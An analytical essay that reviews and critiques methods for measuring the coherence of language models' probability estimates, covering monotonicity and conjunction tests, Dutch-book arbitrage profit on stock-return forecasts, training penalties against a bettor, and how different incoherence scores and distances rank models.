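### A coherent agent that fails the monotonicity test

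An agent with coherent credences can fail the coherence test on sampled shares, although Matta and colleagues regard the 31.0% violation rate as evidence that the model itself is incoherent.

Suppose an agent is asked where the author of an anonymous pamphlet was born. It is 90% sure that the author is A, who it knows was born in Leeds. It gives the remaining 10% to B, who it thinks is equally likely to have been born in York or Hull. Its credences about the birthplace are therefore 0.9 for Leeds, 0.05 for York and 0.05 for Hull. They come from a single probability distribution, so they are coherent.

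The author is in fact B. When the tester tells the agent this and asks where B was born, the agent's confidence falls to 0.5. The test records a violation of 0.4, because 0.9 is greater than 0.5. But the agent has made no mistake. It was confident in Leeds because it thought A was the author, and it has just learned that B is.

Matta and colleagues argue that being right about the full question entails being right about the second step, but this holds only for someone who already knows that B wrote the pamphlet, as the tester does but the agent doesn't. The two questions have the same correct answer, but the agent's credences cover every possibility it takes seriously, including that A wrote the pamphlet. In that case "Leeds" is the right answer to the full question, while the agent's guess about B's birthplace may still be wrong.

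The rules in Betz and Richardson's artificial language don't have this problem. "Taller than" is transitive in every possible ranking, so transitivity constrains credences whatever the agent believes about the players. By contrast, a coherent agent can be wrong about who wrote a pamphlet, because that is an ordinary fact.

An appendix to the study instead describes the pairs as the full question and its first step. That comparison would also be invalid, because someone who can't decide between two authors, both born in Leeds, is sure of the birthplace but not of the author.

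### The conjunction test has the same flaw

The agent does even worse on the conjunction test. Its credence in the correct author, B, is 0.1, and its confidence in the second step given B is 0.5, so the product is 0.05. Its confidence in the full question is 0.9, so the deviation is 0.85.

The product rule is correct, but the test misapplies it by comparing 0.05 with the agent's credence in Leeds. The 0.05 is the agent's credence that B is the author and was born in York, so it should be compared with the agent's credence in York as the full answer, which is also 0.05.

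Coherence limits the confidence in the full question to a range instead of a single value. Let p be the credence in the correct first answer and c the confidence in the second step given that answer.

1. If the correct first answer is true, which has probability p, the agent's best second-step answer has probability c. As an answer to the full question, it therefore has a credence of at least p × c.
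2. If something else is true, which has probability 1 − p, an answer to the full question could have any probability from 0 to 1.
3. The highest credence in a full answer must therefore lie between p × c and p × c + (1 − p).

For the agent, this range runs from 0.05 to 0.95, which includes its 0.9. If p were 0.9 with the same c, the range would be only 0.45 to 0.55. The range shrinks to a single value, as the conjunction test assumes, only when the agent is certain of the correct first answer. A coherent agent's confidence in the full question can therefore exceed its confidence in the second step by as much as (1 − p) × (1 − c).

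A coherent agent's conjunction deviation can therefore be as large as 1 − p. The main model's average deviation of 0.257 is compatible with coherence if its average credence in the correct first answer was 0.743 or lower. It may well have been that low, because Trivedi and colleagues tried to remove questions whose steps a model could answer without reading a supporting paragraph, and Matta and colleagues don't mention providing those paragraphs. But Trivedi and colleagues used models from 2021 or earlier to filter the questions, and newer models probably know more of the answers.

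### What remains of the result

The high normalization deviations remain strong evidence that the ratings are incoherent. This inference assumes only that two different answers to a SimpleQA question can't both be correct, which holds whatever the model believes. Some of the excess could come from the grouping model treating two wordings of the same answer as different answers, but this is unlikely to explain sums of about 6.

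The 31.0% monotonicity violation rate measures how often the model's answers agreed less after it received the correct first answer. A user therefore can't assume that if a model's answers agree on a hard question, they will also agree on one of its parts. Some of the violations may be genuine, but others may come from the noise in 16 samples, so the figure isn't a rate of incoherence.

Matta and colleagues' reasoning also doesn't establish that the model's beliefs are at fault. They say that a structural violation can come from incoherent credences or from an estimator that doesn't reflect them, and that passing their faithfulness tests would rule out the estimator as the cause. But sampled shares failed one of these tests, because the confidence changed by 0.163 on average when the researchers reworded a question without changing its meaning. The only faithfulness test they passed was the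 one they pass by construction.

The study collected p and c for every two-step question, so one should be able to count the scores that lie outside the range coherence allows. A better test would ask for both answers in one reply, for example "A, Leeds". The share of replies with this pair should equal the share naming A in the first step multiplied by the share naming Leeds after the tester supplies A. For the agent in the example, this gives 0.9 = 0.9 × 1, and for "B, York" it gives 0.05 = 0.1 × 0.5. Monotonicity is then valid too, because the credence in a pair of answers cannot exceed the credence in the second answer given the first.

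### Model size, RLHF and chain-of-thought

Matta and colleagues also ran the tests on nine other models, with up to 200 questions per task. The table shows the sampled-share results for the five models with scores on the two-step questions. The last column shows how much confidence varied between wordings of the same question.

| Model | Conjunction deviation | Monotonicity violations | Variation between wordings |
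|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.320 | 14.3% | 0.280 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.244 | 40.0% | 0.498 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.286 | 28.2% | 0.625 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.273 | 22.5% | 0.541 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.247 | 23.7% | 0.584 |

Neither of the two-step tests shows a clear trend with model size. The published standard errors imply that the monotonicity rates are based on 14 to 40 questions per model. The lowest rate, 14.3%, is 2 violations in 14 questions. Among the Llama models, the variation between wordings increases with size. Matta and colleagues say this in their discussion, but elsewhere they write that smaller models are more sensitive to changes in the prompt.

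The paper examines the effect of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly, by comparing Llama 3.1 70B with Nvidia's Nemotron version of it. The calibration error for sampled shares fell from 0.365 to 0.325, but the conjunction deviation rose by 15%. The chance of scoring a right answer above a wrong one fell from 0.591 to 0.498, which is no better than guessing. This contradicts the abstract's claim that RLHF improves the usefulness of the scores. The figures for Llama 3.1 70B are also identical to those listed for Llama 3.3 70B, so the comparison may not isolate the effect of RLHF.

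Chain-of-thought prompting has the model write out its reasoning before it answers. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompts for Llama 3 8B reduced the calibration error from 0.271 to 0.212 and the conjunction deviation from 0.244 to 0.144. The variation between wordings hardly changed. According to the abstract, common interventions leave structural violations unchanged, but the conjunction deviation fell by 41%. This doesn't show that the model became more coherent, because reasoning may only have raised its confidence in the correct first answer, which reduces how much deviation a coherent model could show.

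Nakkiran and colleagues found that reasoning often made the shares of sampled answers worse calibrated on mathematics problems. Base models gave the right answer more often than any other, but their reasoning varied so much, and sometimes went wrong, that the right answer's share of the samples was well below its accuracy. The researchers expect worse calibration when a model can't predict its final answer before it starts reasoning, so the effect of chain-of-thought probably depends on the type of question.

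Matta and colleagues suggest training models to avoid conjunction and monotonicity violations, which they say nobody has tried. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) lists several studies that improved coherence through training, but with other checks. Training on these two checks as they stand would penalise the agent in the birthplace example for having coherent credences. A training penalty should apply only to scores outside the permitted range, or use the version that asks for both answers at once.

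## Dutch-book profit as a measure of incoherence in stock forecasts

Matta and colleagues' two-step tests can classify a coherent agent as incoherent, and Betz and Richardson's Popper metrics can fail to detect incoherence. A test based on betting avoids both mistakes. The tester lists all the possible outcomes, collects the model's credences in various events, and calculates how much a bettor could win for certain by trading at those credences. The result is 0 if the credences are coherent and above 0 if they aren't. Andrews and Sarkar used this test to compare 15 language models on forecasts of stock returns, and other researchers have started using it to train models.

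### De Finetti's theorem

The test relies on a theorem that the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti published in 1937. Imagine that a person will buy or sell bets at prices equal to her credences. With a credence of 0.7 in rain, she will pay 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and she will also sell such a ticket for 70 cents. For any finite list of statements, *Revealed Rationality* gives the theorem as an equivalence between two conditions:

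1. No Dutch book exists against her credences.
2. At least one probability distribution over the possible outcomes produces all of her credences.

The second condition implies the first because, under that distribution, every ticket is worth its price on average. Any combination of purchases and sales then has an expected gain of 0. A combination that made money in every outcome would have an expected gain above 0, so no such combination exists.

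A graph shows how a bettor can profit from incoherent credences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of someone with a credence of 0.51 in a statement and 0.51 in its negation, which can be plotted as the point (0.51, 0.51). One ticket pays $1 if the statement is true, and another pays $1 if it is false, so the pair is worth either (1, 0) or (0, 1). Coherent credences are weighted averages of these two points, so they lie on the straight line between them. This person's point lies just above the line, and the shortest way back is to lower both credences, so this person overprices both tickets. A bettor can therefore sell them both tickets for $1.02 and later pay out exactly $1, for a certain profit of $0.02.

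With more statements, the coherent credences fill a flat-sided shape whose corners are the possible outcomes. Incoherent credences lie beyond at least one of the sides. The direction perpendicular to that side determines how many tickets of each kind the bettor buys or sells.

Because the theorem's converse also holds, credences that pass the test are coherent. A forecaster can pass all ten of the checks for forecasters and still be incoherent.

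### Atoms, events and stakes

To find the best Dutch book, the tester first divides the possibilities into atoms. An atom is an outcome described in enough detail to determine whether each event in the test happens. If the events are rain and wind, there are four atoms: both, rain alone, wind alone and neither.

A table M has a row for each event and a column for each atom. The entry Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in atom j and 0 if it doesn't. Let pᵢ be the model's credence in event i, and let the stake bᵢ be the number of tickets the bettor buys on that event, with negative numbers for sales. Each ticket pays 1 if the event happens. In atom j, the bettor's total gain is

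Σᵢ bᵢ × (Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ)

She chooses her bets to make her smallest gain across the atoms as large as possible. The sizes of her stakes, |b₁| + |b₂| + …, may add up to at most 1, because without a limit she could double any guaranteed profit by doubling her bets. The arbitrage profit is the largest gain she can guarantee within this limit. In the example with two credences of 0.51, she sells half a ticket on each side and makes 0.01.

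This is a linear program, which standard software solves exactly. It maximises a number t while requiring the gain in each atom to be at least t.

### Profit as a distance

The arbitrage profit can also be interpreted without reference to betting, as the smallest d for which changing each credence by at most d can make the whole set coherent. To derive this, let π be a probability distribution over the atoms, and write (Mπ)ᵢ for the probability π assigns to event i.

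1. Fix the stakes. The bettor's smallest gain across the atoms is also her smallest expected gain across all distributions π, because an average is never below the lowest of the numbers that go into it. The profit is therefore the maximum over stakes of the minimum over π of Σᵢ bᵢ × ((Mπ)ᵢ − pᵢ).
2. By the minimax theorem, the value stays the same if an opponent picks π first and the bettor picks her stakes afterwards. The theorem applies because the sum is linear in both the stakes and π, and both come from closed, bounded and convex sets.
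3. Once the bettor knows π, she does best to put her whole stake on the event with the largest gap between (Mπ)ᵢ and pᵢ. Her gain is then that gap.

The result is

profit = min over π of max over i of |(Mπ)ᵢ − pᵢ|

Dragonevskiy gives the same proof and credits the equivalence to Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002) and De Bona and Finger (2015).

Andrews and Sarkar illustrate the calculation with credences about a stock's return the next day. The credences are 0.4000 and 0.3833 for two adjacent ranges, and 0.8167 for the two ranges combined. The first two add up to 0.7833, so the combined credence is 0.0334 too high. The bettor buys a third of a ticket on each range for a total of 0.2611 and sells a third of a ticket on the combination for 0.2722. Her winnings cover what she owes if the return lands in either range, and no ticket pays out if it lands in neither, so she keeps the difference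 of 0.0111 in every case.

The nearest coherent credences are 0.0111 away. Raising the first two to 0.4111 and 0.3944 and lowering the third to 0.8056 makes the first two sum to the third, apart from rounding. Changing each credence by less than that would not close the gap of 0.0334.

The mistake may have come from miscounting. The three credences equal 24/60, 23/60 and 49/60, and the prompts in the experiment list the stock's previous 60 daily returns. The numerators look like counts of past returns in each range, with a miscount of two somewhere. Credences based on correct counts would always be coherent, because past frequencies form a probability distribution.

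### Fifteen models and one hundred stock-days

Andrews and Sarkar drew 100 stock-days, each a particular stock on a particular date. The prompt gives the date and the 60 most recent daily returns, each divided by the standard deviation of those returns. It then defines four ranges for the next day's scaled return, from "below −1" to "at least 1". The basic version of the prompt doesn't name the company.

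The four ranges are the atoms, and the events are the 14 combinations of one, two or three ranges. Each session presents one event, and the model replies with a single probability to four decimal places. To compare the 15 models, Andrews and Sarkar asked each one 1,400 questions. The whole study used 365,100 questions, of which 345,500 went to GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model that they also used for their other experiments.

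GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest mean profit, 0.0021, and Mistral Small 3.2 had the highest, 0.1994. Rounding to four decimal places can't account for even the lowest profit, because it moves a credence by at most 0.00005. The highest profit was not far from 0.25, which is what a model would have if it answered 0.5 to all 14 questions, because its credences in the four single ranges would add up to 2 instead of 1.

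GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI released in 2025, was more coherent on this test than several of the strongest models of mid-2026, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. This doesn't show that GPT-OSS-120B has better-organised beliefs, because Andrews and Sarkar left every model at its provider's default reasoning setting, and the models may have put very different amounts of work into each answer. If answering well mostly means counting 60 numbers correctly, a small model that counts carefully will beat a stronger one that estimates. The profit of 0.0021 against GPT-OSS-120B would require only one answer to be off by one count in a quarter of the panels of 14.

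The models' accuracy varied much less than their coherence, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216. Daily stock returns are very hard to predict, which leaves little room for one model to beat another. If scaled returns were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and the middle ranges met at 0, a forecaster who knew this would have an average Brier score of about 0.205, which is inside the models' range.

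Even so, the ranking by profit was close to the ranking by Brier score, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Some correlation is unavoidable. Dragonevskiy extends an older theorem that moving incoherent forecasts to the nearest coherent ones, measured by squared distance, lowers the total squared error by at least that squared distance, whatever happens. For Mistral Small 3.2, at least one of the 14 answers has to move by 0.1994 on average, so the guaranteed improvement in its Brier score is at least 0.1994² / 14, or about 0.003. The improvement would be several times larger if many of the answers had to move that far. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that coherence would predict accuracy in a field where good forecasts depend on knowledge that isn't in the prompt.

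### What raised and lowered the profit

Andrews and Sarkar then varied the questions they put to GPT-OSS-120B.

| Change | Effect on mean profit |
|---|---|
| Events that cover several days or two stocks | Higher |
| An irrelevant remark in the prompt | Higher in most cases, by up to about ten times |
| An event and its complement in one query | Lower |
| Two events in one query, neither of which implies the other | Higher |
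| All 14 events in one query | Almost zero |
| The average of up to five answers | Slightly lower |

Joint events, such as two stocks both falling sharply on the same day, are harder to estimate and give the bettor more equations to exploit. To separate the effect of the number of events from that of the relations between them, Andrews and Sarkar compared sets of eight events, each containing the four ranges for stock A and four joint events about stocks A and B. In the "linked" sets, the joint events completely divided one of stock A's ranges according to where stock B's return landed, so their probabilities had to add up to the probability of that range. In the "dispersed" sets, each joint event belonged to a different range, which left only inequalities between the probability of a joint event and those of its parts. Mean profit was 0.00097 higher for the linked sets, and 0.0021 higher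 in a similar comparison that used one stock on two days.

They conclude that incoherence increases when events have richer logical relations. The score does increase, but the model's errors need not be any worse on the linked sets, because the same kind of error is easier to detect there. An error of 0.02 in the credence for a joint event always violates an equation that otherwise held exactly, but it usually leaves an inequality satisfied.

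Forecasts for distant dates were also less coherent. For questions about a single trading day two, five or ten years away, the mean profits were 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077, three to four times the next-day figure. There was no trend from two years to ten. The distance may not be the cause, because these prompts also contained extra instructions, such as to assume that the stock was still listed.

Seven versions of the prompt contained a remark from the person asking. Dutch-book profit rose most when the person expressed optimism about the stock or, as a self-confessed amateur, reported a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. It also rose significantly when the person mentioned having had coffee, being scared about the stock, having savings in the company, or having a phone battery at 70%. Even if some of these remarks contain a little information about the stock, the credences should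 still be coherent, because the same remark came with all 14 questions.

A small bias can cause a tenfold increase. Suppose a model starts with coherent credences and a mention of 70% moves every answer 5% of the way to 0.7. Its credences in the four ranges then add up to 1.09, and the profit is 0.0225, about ten times GPT-OSS-120B's 0.0021. No single answer would look odd, since none would have moved by more than 0.035.

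Andrews and Sarkar also tried adding useful information to the prompts. Some prompts gave the observed frequency of each range or told the model to count the frequencies, while others named the company or added a recent headline about it. These additions lowered the profit in some cases. The effect may depend on the kind of information, because supplying the frequencies removes the need to count, while a headline gives the model a reason to depart from the counts, and it has to set the size of that departure separately for each question.

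Putting all 14 events in one query reduced the profit to about what rounding would produce, but pairing loosely related events raised it. Grouping helps only when the query includes events whose probabilities the model can add or subtract. Filbry and colleagues saw a similar drop when they asked their forecasting questions within a single dialogue.

The Dutch-book profit against averaged credences is never higher than the average profit against the separate answers. It can be lower because errors partly cancel when one answer overstates an event's probability and another understates it. Averaging reduced the profit against GPT-OSS-120B only modestly, because 95% of the model's answers were identical in all five repetitions. Its incoherence on these questions was therefore mostly systematic. By contrast, Yuan and colleagues removed most of the squared error on negations in GPT-5.1's forecasts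 of news events by averaging ten answers. Whether noise matters seems to depend on the task, and a model's answers have little room to vary when it finds them by counting.

Andrews and Sarkar acknowledge that their evidence comes from one kind of forecast and that they tested different prompts on only one model, GPT-OSS-120B. They haven't shown that the ranking of the 15 models would stay the same if they asked the questions differently. This matters because changing the prompt had a large effect relative to GPT-OSS-120B's score, though even a tenfold increase in that score would leave it far below Mistral Small 3.2's. GPT-OSS-120B also had the least room to improve, because its score started closest to zero.

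The score also depends on the set of events. Adding an event can raise the profit but can't lower it, since the bettor can ignore the new event. A profit of 0.01 therefore doesn't indicate the same degree of incoherence on 14 events as on 100, and testers should only compare models on identical sets.

### Training against the bettor

The profit is a continuous number that a program can calculate without knowing what happened, so developers could use it as a penalty in training. Isaiah Andrews, who co-wrote the stock study, describes how this might work in *Revealed Rationality*. A program generates a set of atoms and events, prompts the model for its credences, and adds the arbitrage profit to the training loss. Each batch gives the model a fixed role, such as a weather forecaster, because it isn't clear that a model playing two characters should have the same credences in both roles. The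 program can also describe one event in several ways, so that the model is penalized if its answer changes with the wording. A second model could search for new sets of events on which the first one does badly.

The bettor's stakes also show which credences to change. Lowering the price of a ticket that she sells reduces her profit in proportion to her stake. But she trades on only some of the events, and the penalty gives no direct reason to change the credences for the rest. If a set contains several separate violations, training might have to remove them one after another.

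*Revealed Rationality* reports no training experiment. It stresses that coherence does not determine which probability distribution a model ends up with, so the penalty can only supplement other training signals. A practical problem is that the linear program grows with the number of atoms, which are the possible combinations of truth values, and twenty unrelated statements have over a million of them.

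In earlier work, Yuan and colleagues instead trained models using a list of checks. They penalised squared violations for complements and for full lists of alternatives, as well as answers that gave an event a higher probability than something it implies. They applied these penalties to invented questions, which the accuracy term in their loss had to leave out because the outcomes were unknown. Training on outcomes alone can also improve coherence. Measured by the trader's guaranteed gain, the forecasting model in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* improved by 67% on the check for consequences, 33% on paraphrases and 15% overall. Its overall improvement was only 4% on the score based on a noise model.

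*Rethinking LLM Confidence*, by Matta, Naphade and Zou, describes Reinforcement Learning from Exploitation, a method that further trains a finished model by penalizing it for Dutch books based on four types of coherence condition. They report that it produced more coherent confidence estimates than fine-tuning on the Brier score, both on questions like those in training and on other kinds. They infer that training against axiom violations is more effective than training on labelled answers. This holds for coherence, which their method targets directly, but it doesn't imply that the confidence estimates are more accurate.

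A penalty based on a real Dutch book would not apply to the coherent agent who mistook A for the author of a pamphlet. No bettor can be sure of winning against this agent, because it is logically possible that A wrote the pamphlet. A bettor would seem to have a sure win only if the tester's list of atoms left out every outcome in which A wrote it. The list must therefore include every logically possible outcome, even those the tester knows to be false.

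Dragonevskiy has published the most detailed results. Since checking full coherence is NP-complete, his bettor trades on only two related answers at a time, either a statement and its negation or one statement in two question formats. In the main experiment, he trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model, ten times with each of two objectives. A later experiment added a version with the calibration term but no bettor. The table gives the guaranteed profits on statements outside the training set, as a median for negation pairs and a mean for format pairs.

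| Training | Profit from negations | Profit from question formats |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.097 |
| Correct answers only | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| Correct answers and calibration | 0.118 | 0.137 |
| Correct answers, calibration and bettor | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

The third row shows that the calibration term accounts for part of the improvement on negations. It trains the model towards the right answer for both a statement and its negation, which already pushes the two credences towards a sum of 1. But on question formats, only the version with the bettor improved. That version was no less accurate, scoring 84.8% on facts outside the training set, compared with 83.2% for training on correct answers only.

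The improvement also extended to relations on which the bettor never traded. Training on correct answers alone raised the mean profit from transitivity, in comparisons such as which of three things is largest, from 0.004 to 0.020. Training with the bettor and the calibration term lowered it to 0.0015. But some of what the model learned was specific to the training material. In a repetition with Phi-3.5, a model from a different family, negation profits were close to zero for the wording used in training and 0.0052 for wording not used in training, which was still 24 times lower than without the bettor.

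Dragonevskiy also tested whether a bettor has to know the logic in advance. He replaced the exact calculation with a small neural network that divided a budget among four genuine Dutch books and four decoys, which paired unrelated statements. The network's only inputs were the prices and surface features such as negation words. Training raised the share of the budget it put on the genuine books from about 50% to 75%. This is a first step towards finding incoherence in ordinary text, where nobody has listed the atoms, but the network only had to choose among prepared candidates.

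A developer could skip the training and use the linear program to correct the credences afterwards. Dragonevskiy tried this on the untrained model. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2% for pairs of a statement and its negation but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% for pairs in different wordings. This fall is compatible with the theorem that such corrections always reduce squared error. For example, if the model gives a true statement 0.55 in one wording and 0.30 in another, averaging them to 0.425 lowers the total squared error from 0.69 to 0.66. But both credences are now below 0.5, so the model is wrong in both wordings instead of one.

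The settings that worked for the small model were less reliable at 7 billion parameters. One of four runs collapsed, and its accuracy on facts was only 51.3%. Dragonevskiy then tried a weaker penalty for the bettor's profit in two runs and a stronger calibration term in two others. None of these four runs collapsed, but two runs per setting are too few to show that either change reliably prevents collapse.

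## How the violation scores differ on the same answers

Li and colleagues report the average gap between the two sides of an equation. Betz and Richardson square each gap before averaging, Paleka and colleagues count the gaps above a threshold, and Andrews and Sarkar calculate a bettor's profit. Readers can't compare these numbers directly, because two scores may rank the same two models in opposite orders.

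### Many small gaps or one large gap

Suppose two models each assign credences to ten statements and their negations. Model 1 gives 0.55 to both statements in every pair, so each pair adds up to 1.1. Model 2 is coherent on nine pairs but gives 0.75 to both statements in the tenth, which adds up to 1.5.

| Score | Used by | Model 1 | Model 2 | Worse model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs with a trader score of at least 0.01 | Paleka and colleagues | 100% | 10% | 1 |
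| Mean absolute gap | Li and colleagues | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Mean signed gap | Zhu and Griffiths | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Mean squared gap | Betz and Richardson | 0.010 | 0.025 | 2 |
| Mean trader score | Paleka and colleagues | 0.010 | 0.029 | 2 |
| Arbitrage profit, all ten pairs together | Andrews and Sarkar | 0.05 | 0.25 | 2 |
| Largest gap | | 0.10 | 0.50 | 2 |

Model 2's gap is five times as large as model 1's but occurs a tenth as often, so its average gap is half as large. Squaring makes the one large gap count 25 times as much as a small one, so model 2's average squared gap is 2.5 times as large as model 1's.

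The arbitrage profit depends on how the tester groups the questions. A bettor who can trade on all ten pairs at once puts her whole stake on the worst pair. If she had to trade on each pair separately, her average profit would be 0.05 against model 1 and 0.025 against model 2, so model 1 would look worse.

The violation rate depends heavily on the threshold. If model 1 answered 0.545 instead of 0.55, its trader score would fall to 0.008 on every pair and its violation rate would drop from 100% to 0%. If only gaps above 0.2 counted as violations, the rate would be 0% for model 1 and 10% for model 2.

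On statements and their negations, Li and colleagues found a mean absolute gap of 0.122 for the stated probabilities of Qwen3.8-27B, while Yuan and colleagues found a root mean square gap of about 0.22 for GPT-5.1. Even if the questions had been the same, these figures wouldn't show that GPT-5.1 was less coherent. No gap can exceed 1, so a root mean square of 0.22 is compatible with any mean absolute gap from about 0.05 to 0.22.

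The right score depends on how people will use the answers. Someone who makes many small bets at a model's probabilities can lose in proportion to the average gap, whereas someone who relies on a single answer for an important decision should worry more about rare large gaps. None of the scores in the table measures whether a gap changes a decision. For example, if a model gives 0.55 to both a statement and its negation, a user who acts on any probability above 0.5 would act on both. If the model instead gives 0.85 to the statement and 0.25 to its negation, the gap is still 0.1, but the user would act only on the statement.

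### Distance to the nearest coherent credences

A gap measures how far credences are from satisfying a particular equation. Hess and Levine instead measure the incoherence of a whole set of credences by the smallest change that would make it coherent. They use a function that gives the penalty for changing one credence, add up the penalties over all the events, and find the lowest total among all coherent sets.

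If distance is the sum of squared changes, the coherent credences nearest to 0.6 in A and 0.5 in "not A" are 0.55 and 0.45. Each credence changes by 0.05, so the distance is 2 × 0.05² = 0.005.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is another possible cost. Let p be the credence in A, and let r be 1 minus the credence in "not A", which is the credence in A that the second answer implies. The lowest total is then

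−2 log(√(pr) + √((1 − p)(1 − r)))

which is 0.0102 in the example. This is also the formula for Paleka and colleagues' trader score on a negation pair, so their trader's guaranteed gain is a distance to the nearest coherent credences.

The divergence isn't symmetric, because it weights the logarithms by whichever credences come first. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) notes that the nearest coherent credences can therefore depend on the order. If a model gives 0.89 to A and 0.01 to "not A", the repaired credence in A is 0.966 with the coherent credences first, as in the formula above, and 0.94 with the model's own credences first. Minimizing squared changes also gives 0.94.

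The formula also fails when a model gives 0 to both a statement and its negation. The divergence is then infinite, and so is the average over any test that includes the pair. A tester can replace every 0 with a small number, but the score depends on the number chosen. The pair scores 3.2 if the replacement is 0.01 and 5.5 if it is 0.001. The squared distance for the original pair is 0.5, with no replacement needed.

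*Updating Incoherent Credences* (De Bona and Staffel, 2021) lists three other common distances. The Manhattan distance is the sum of the absolute changes, the Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the Chebyshev distance is the largest absolute change. All three are above zero for the impossible heights example, which has credences of 0.9 in "a is taller than b", 0.9 in "b is taller than c" and 0.1 in "a is taller than c".

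Probability theory requires the last credence to be at least 0.9 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.8, so the three credences miss this requirement by 0.7. Lowering the first two by a third of this gap, or 0.233, and raising the last by the same amount gives 0.667, 0.667 and 0.333. These are coherent because they are the probabilities when the rankings abc, bca and cab are equally likely. If every credence moved by less than 0.233, the changes would total less than 0.7 and wouldn't close the gap.

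| Score for the impossible heights | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan distance | 0.700 | Sure loss if the stake on each ticket is at most 1 |
| Squared Euclidean distance | 0.163 | Smallest possible fall in total squared error after the repair |
| Chebyshev distance | 0.233 | Sure loss if all the stakes add up to at most 1 |
| Each of the four Popper metrics | 0 | No violation found |

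Unlike the Popper metrics, the distances depend on what "taller than" means, because the tester has to specify which combinations of statements are possible before calculating the distances.

Andrews and Sarkar's arbitrage profit, which uses one cap shared across all tickets, corresponds to the Chebyshev distance. De Bona and Staffel prefer to cap the stake on each ticket separately, and report that the sure loss then equals the Manhattan distance. With separate caps, a bettor makes 1.0 from model 1 and 0.5 from model 2, so model 1 is worse again. Repeating model 2's mistake on all ten pairs would raise this loss from 0.5 to 5 but leave the arbitrage profit at 0.25. Testers can therefore use separate caps to measure total incoherence and the shared cap to measure how bad the worst part is.

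*Measures of incoherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2002) scales a loss in still other ways, dividing it by amounts defined from the viewpoint of the gambler, the bookie or a neutral party. A profit is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester says what limits the stakes.

A distance also helps with belief updates, where Bayes' theorem can give incoherent results if the starting credences are incoherent. In De Bona and Staffel's example, two people have credences of 0.4 in "A and B", 0.4 in "B and not A", 0.9 in B and 0.1 in "not B". These are incoherent because the first two should add up to the credence in B, but they add up to 0.8. If they learn B, the ratio formula gives 0.4 / 0.9 = 0.44 for both A and "not A", which add up to only 0.89. One person plans to move to 0.5 and 0.5, and the other to 0.3 and 0.7. Both plans lead to coherent credences, but the first fits better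 with the equal credences they started from. De Bona and Staffel propose judging a plan by how much incoherence it adds to the incoherence already there. The tests of belief updates don't separate added incoherence from existing incoherence, so a model may score badly on updating because its credences were incoherent before it saw any evidence.

### Coherence and guaranteed accuracy

Distances to coherence also have a justification that doesn't involve betting. The table shows the sum of the Brier losses (squared errors) for A and "not A" before and after the repair.

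| Credences in A and "not A" | Loss if A is true | Loss if A is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.50 | 0.410 | 0.610 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.405 | 0.605 |

Moving from (0.6, 0.5) to (0.55, 0.45) reduces the loss by 0.005 whether A is true or false, so anyone with the original credences could have been more accurate without knowing anything about A. The reduction equals the squared distance between the two pairs because of Pythagoras's theorem. On a graph with the two credences as coordinates, the coherent pairs form a line through both outcomes, (1, 0) and (0, 1). The shortest path from (0.6, 0.5) to this line meets it at a right angle at (0.55, 0.45). The squared distance from (0.6, 0.5) to either outcome is therefore 0.005 plus the squared distance from (0.55, 0.45) to that outcome.

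Moving to the nearest coherent credences by Kullback–Leibler divergence improves the logarithmic score by 0.0102 whether A is true or false. The improvement from the prices set by Paleka and colleagues' trader is also the same in both cases. Both distances therefore measure how much accuracy a set of credences is certain to lose.

This argument supports some ways of becoming coherent but not others. Moving from 0.6 and 0.5 to 0.5 and 0.5 also produces coherent credences, but if A is true the Brier loss rises from 0.41 to 0.50. Moving part of the way towards 0.55 and 0.45, for example to 0.58 and 0.48, lowers the loss whether A is true or false, although the credences are still incoherent. De Bona and Staffel (2017), in *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters*, conclude that reducing incoherence and increasing accuracy are compatible but not equivalent aims, and that certain ways of reducing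 incoherence always improve accuracy.

The argument also doesn't show that the more coherent of two models is more accurate. A model with credences of 0.1 in A and 0.9 in "not A" is coherent, but if A is true, its loss is 1.62, about four times that of the incoherent model with credences of 0.6 and 0.5.

The accuracy argument also fails for some measures of error. With absolute instead of squared errors, the total loss for 0.6 and 0.5 is 0.9 if A is true and 1.1 if it is false, and moving to 0.55 and 0.45 changes neither figure. The accuracy argument therefore can't justify the Manhattan distance, which leaves only the argument about bets. Konek objects in *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value* that the size of a possible Dutch book is a poor measure of how useful credences are for guiding action. The objection seems especially strong for language models, since few of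 their users face anyone trying to exploit every inconsistency.

### A test that allows "neither true nor false"

*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* shows with real models how much a violation rate and a distance can differ. The researchers trained probes on 12 open-weight chat models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, rather than asking the models for probabilities. Probes are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, and here they estimate whether the model treats a statement as true, false or neither.

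The statements were about city locations, drug uses and word meanings. For the "neither" statements, the researchers invented names, as in "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". The probe assigns each statement three probabilities that add up to 1. Another probe does the same for conditional statements of the form "Given x, P", where P is a statement the model believes and x is one it doesn't disbelieve.

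If x is false, the conditional counts as neither true nor false. Otherwise it has the same value as P. The nine probabilities for P, x and the conditional are coherent if a single distribution over the values of P and x could have produced them. Such a distribution exists exactly when four conditions hold. The last column gives the range of violation rates across the 12 models and three subjects.

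| Condition on "Given x, P" | Pairs that violate it |
|---|---|
| It is no more likely to be true than P is | 2% to 13% |
| It is no more likely to be false than P is | 45% to 94% |
| It is at least as likely to be "neither" as x is to be false | 3% to 32% |
| It is no more likely to be "neither" than the probabilities of "x is false" and "P is neither" combined | 68% to 97% |

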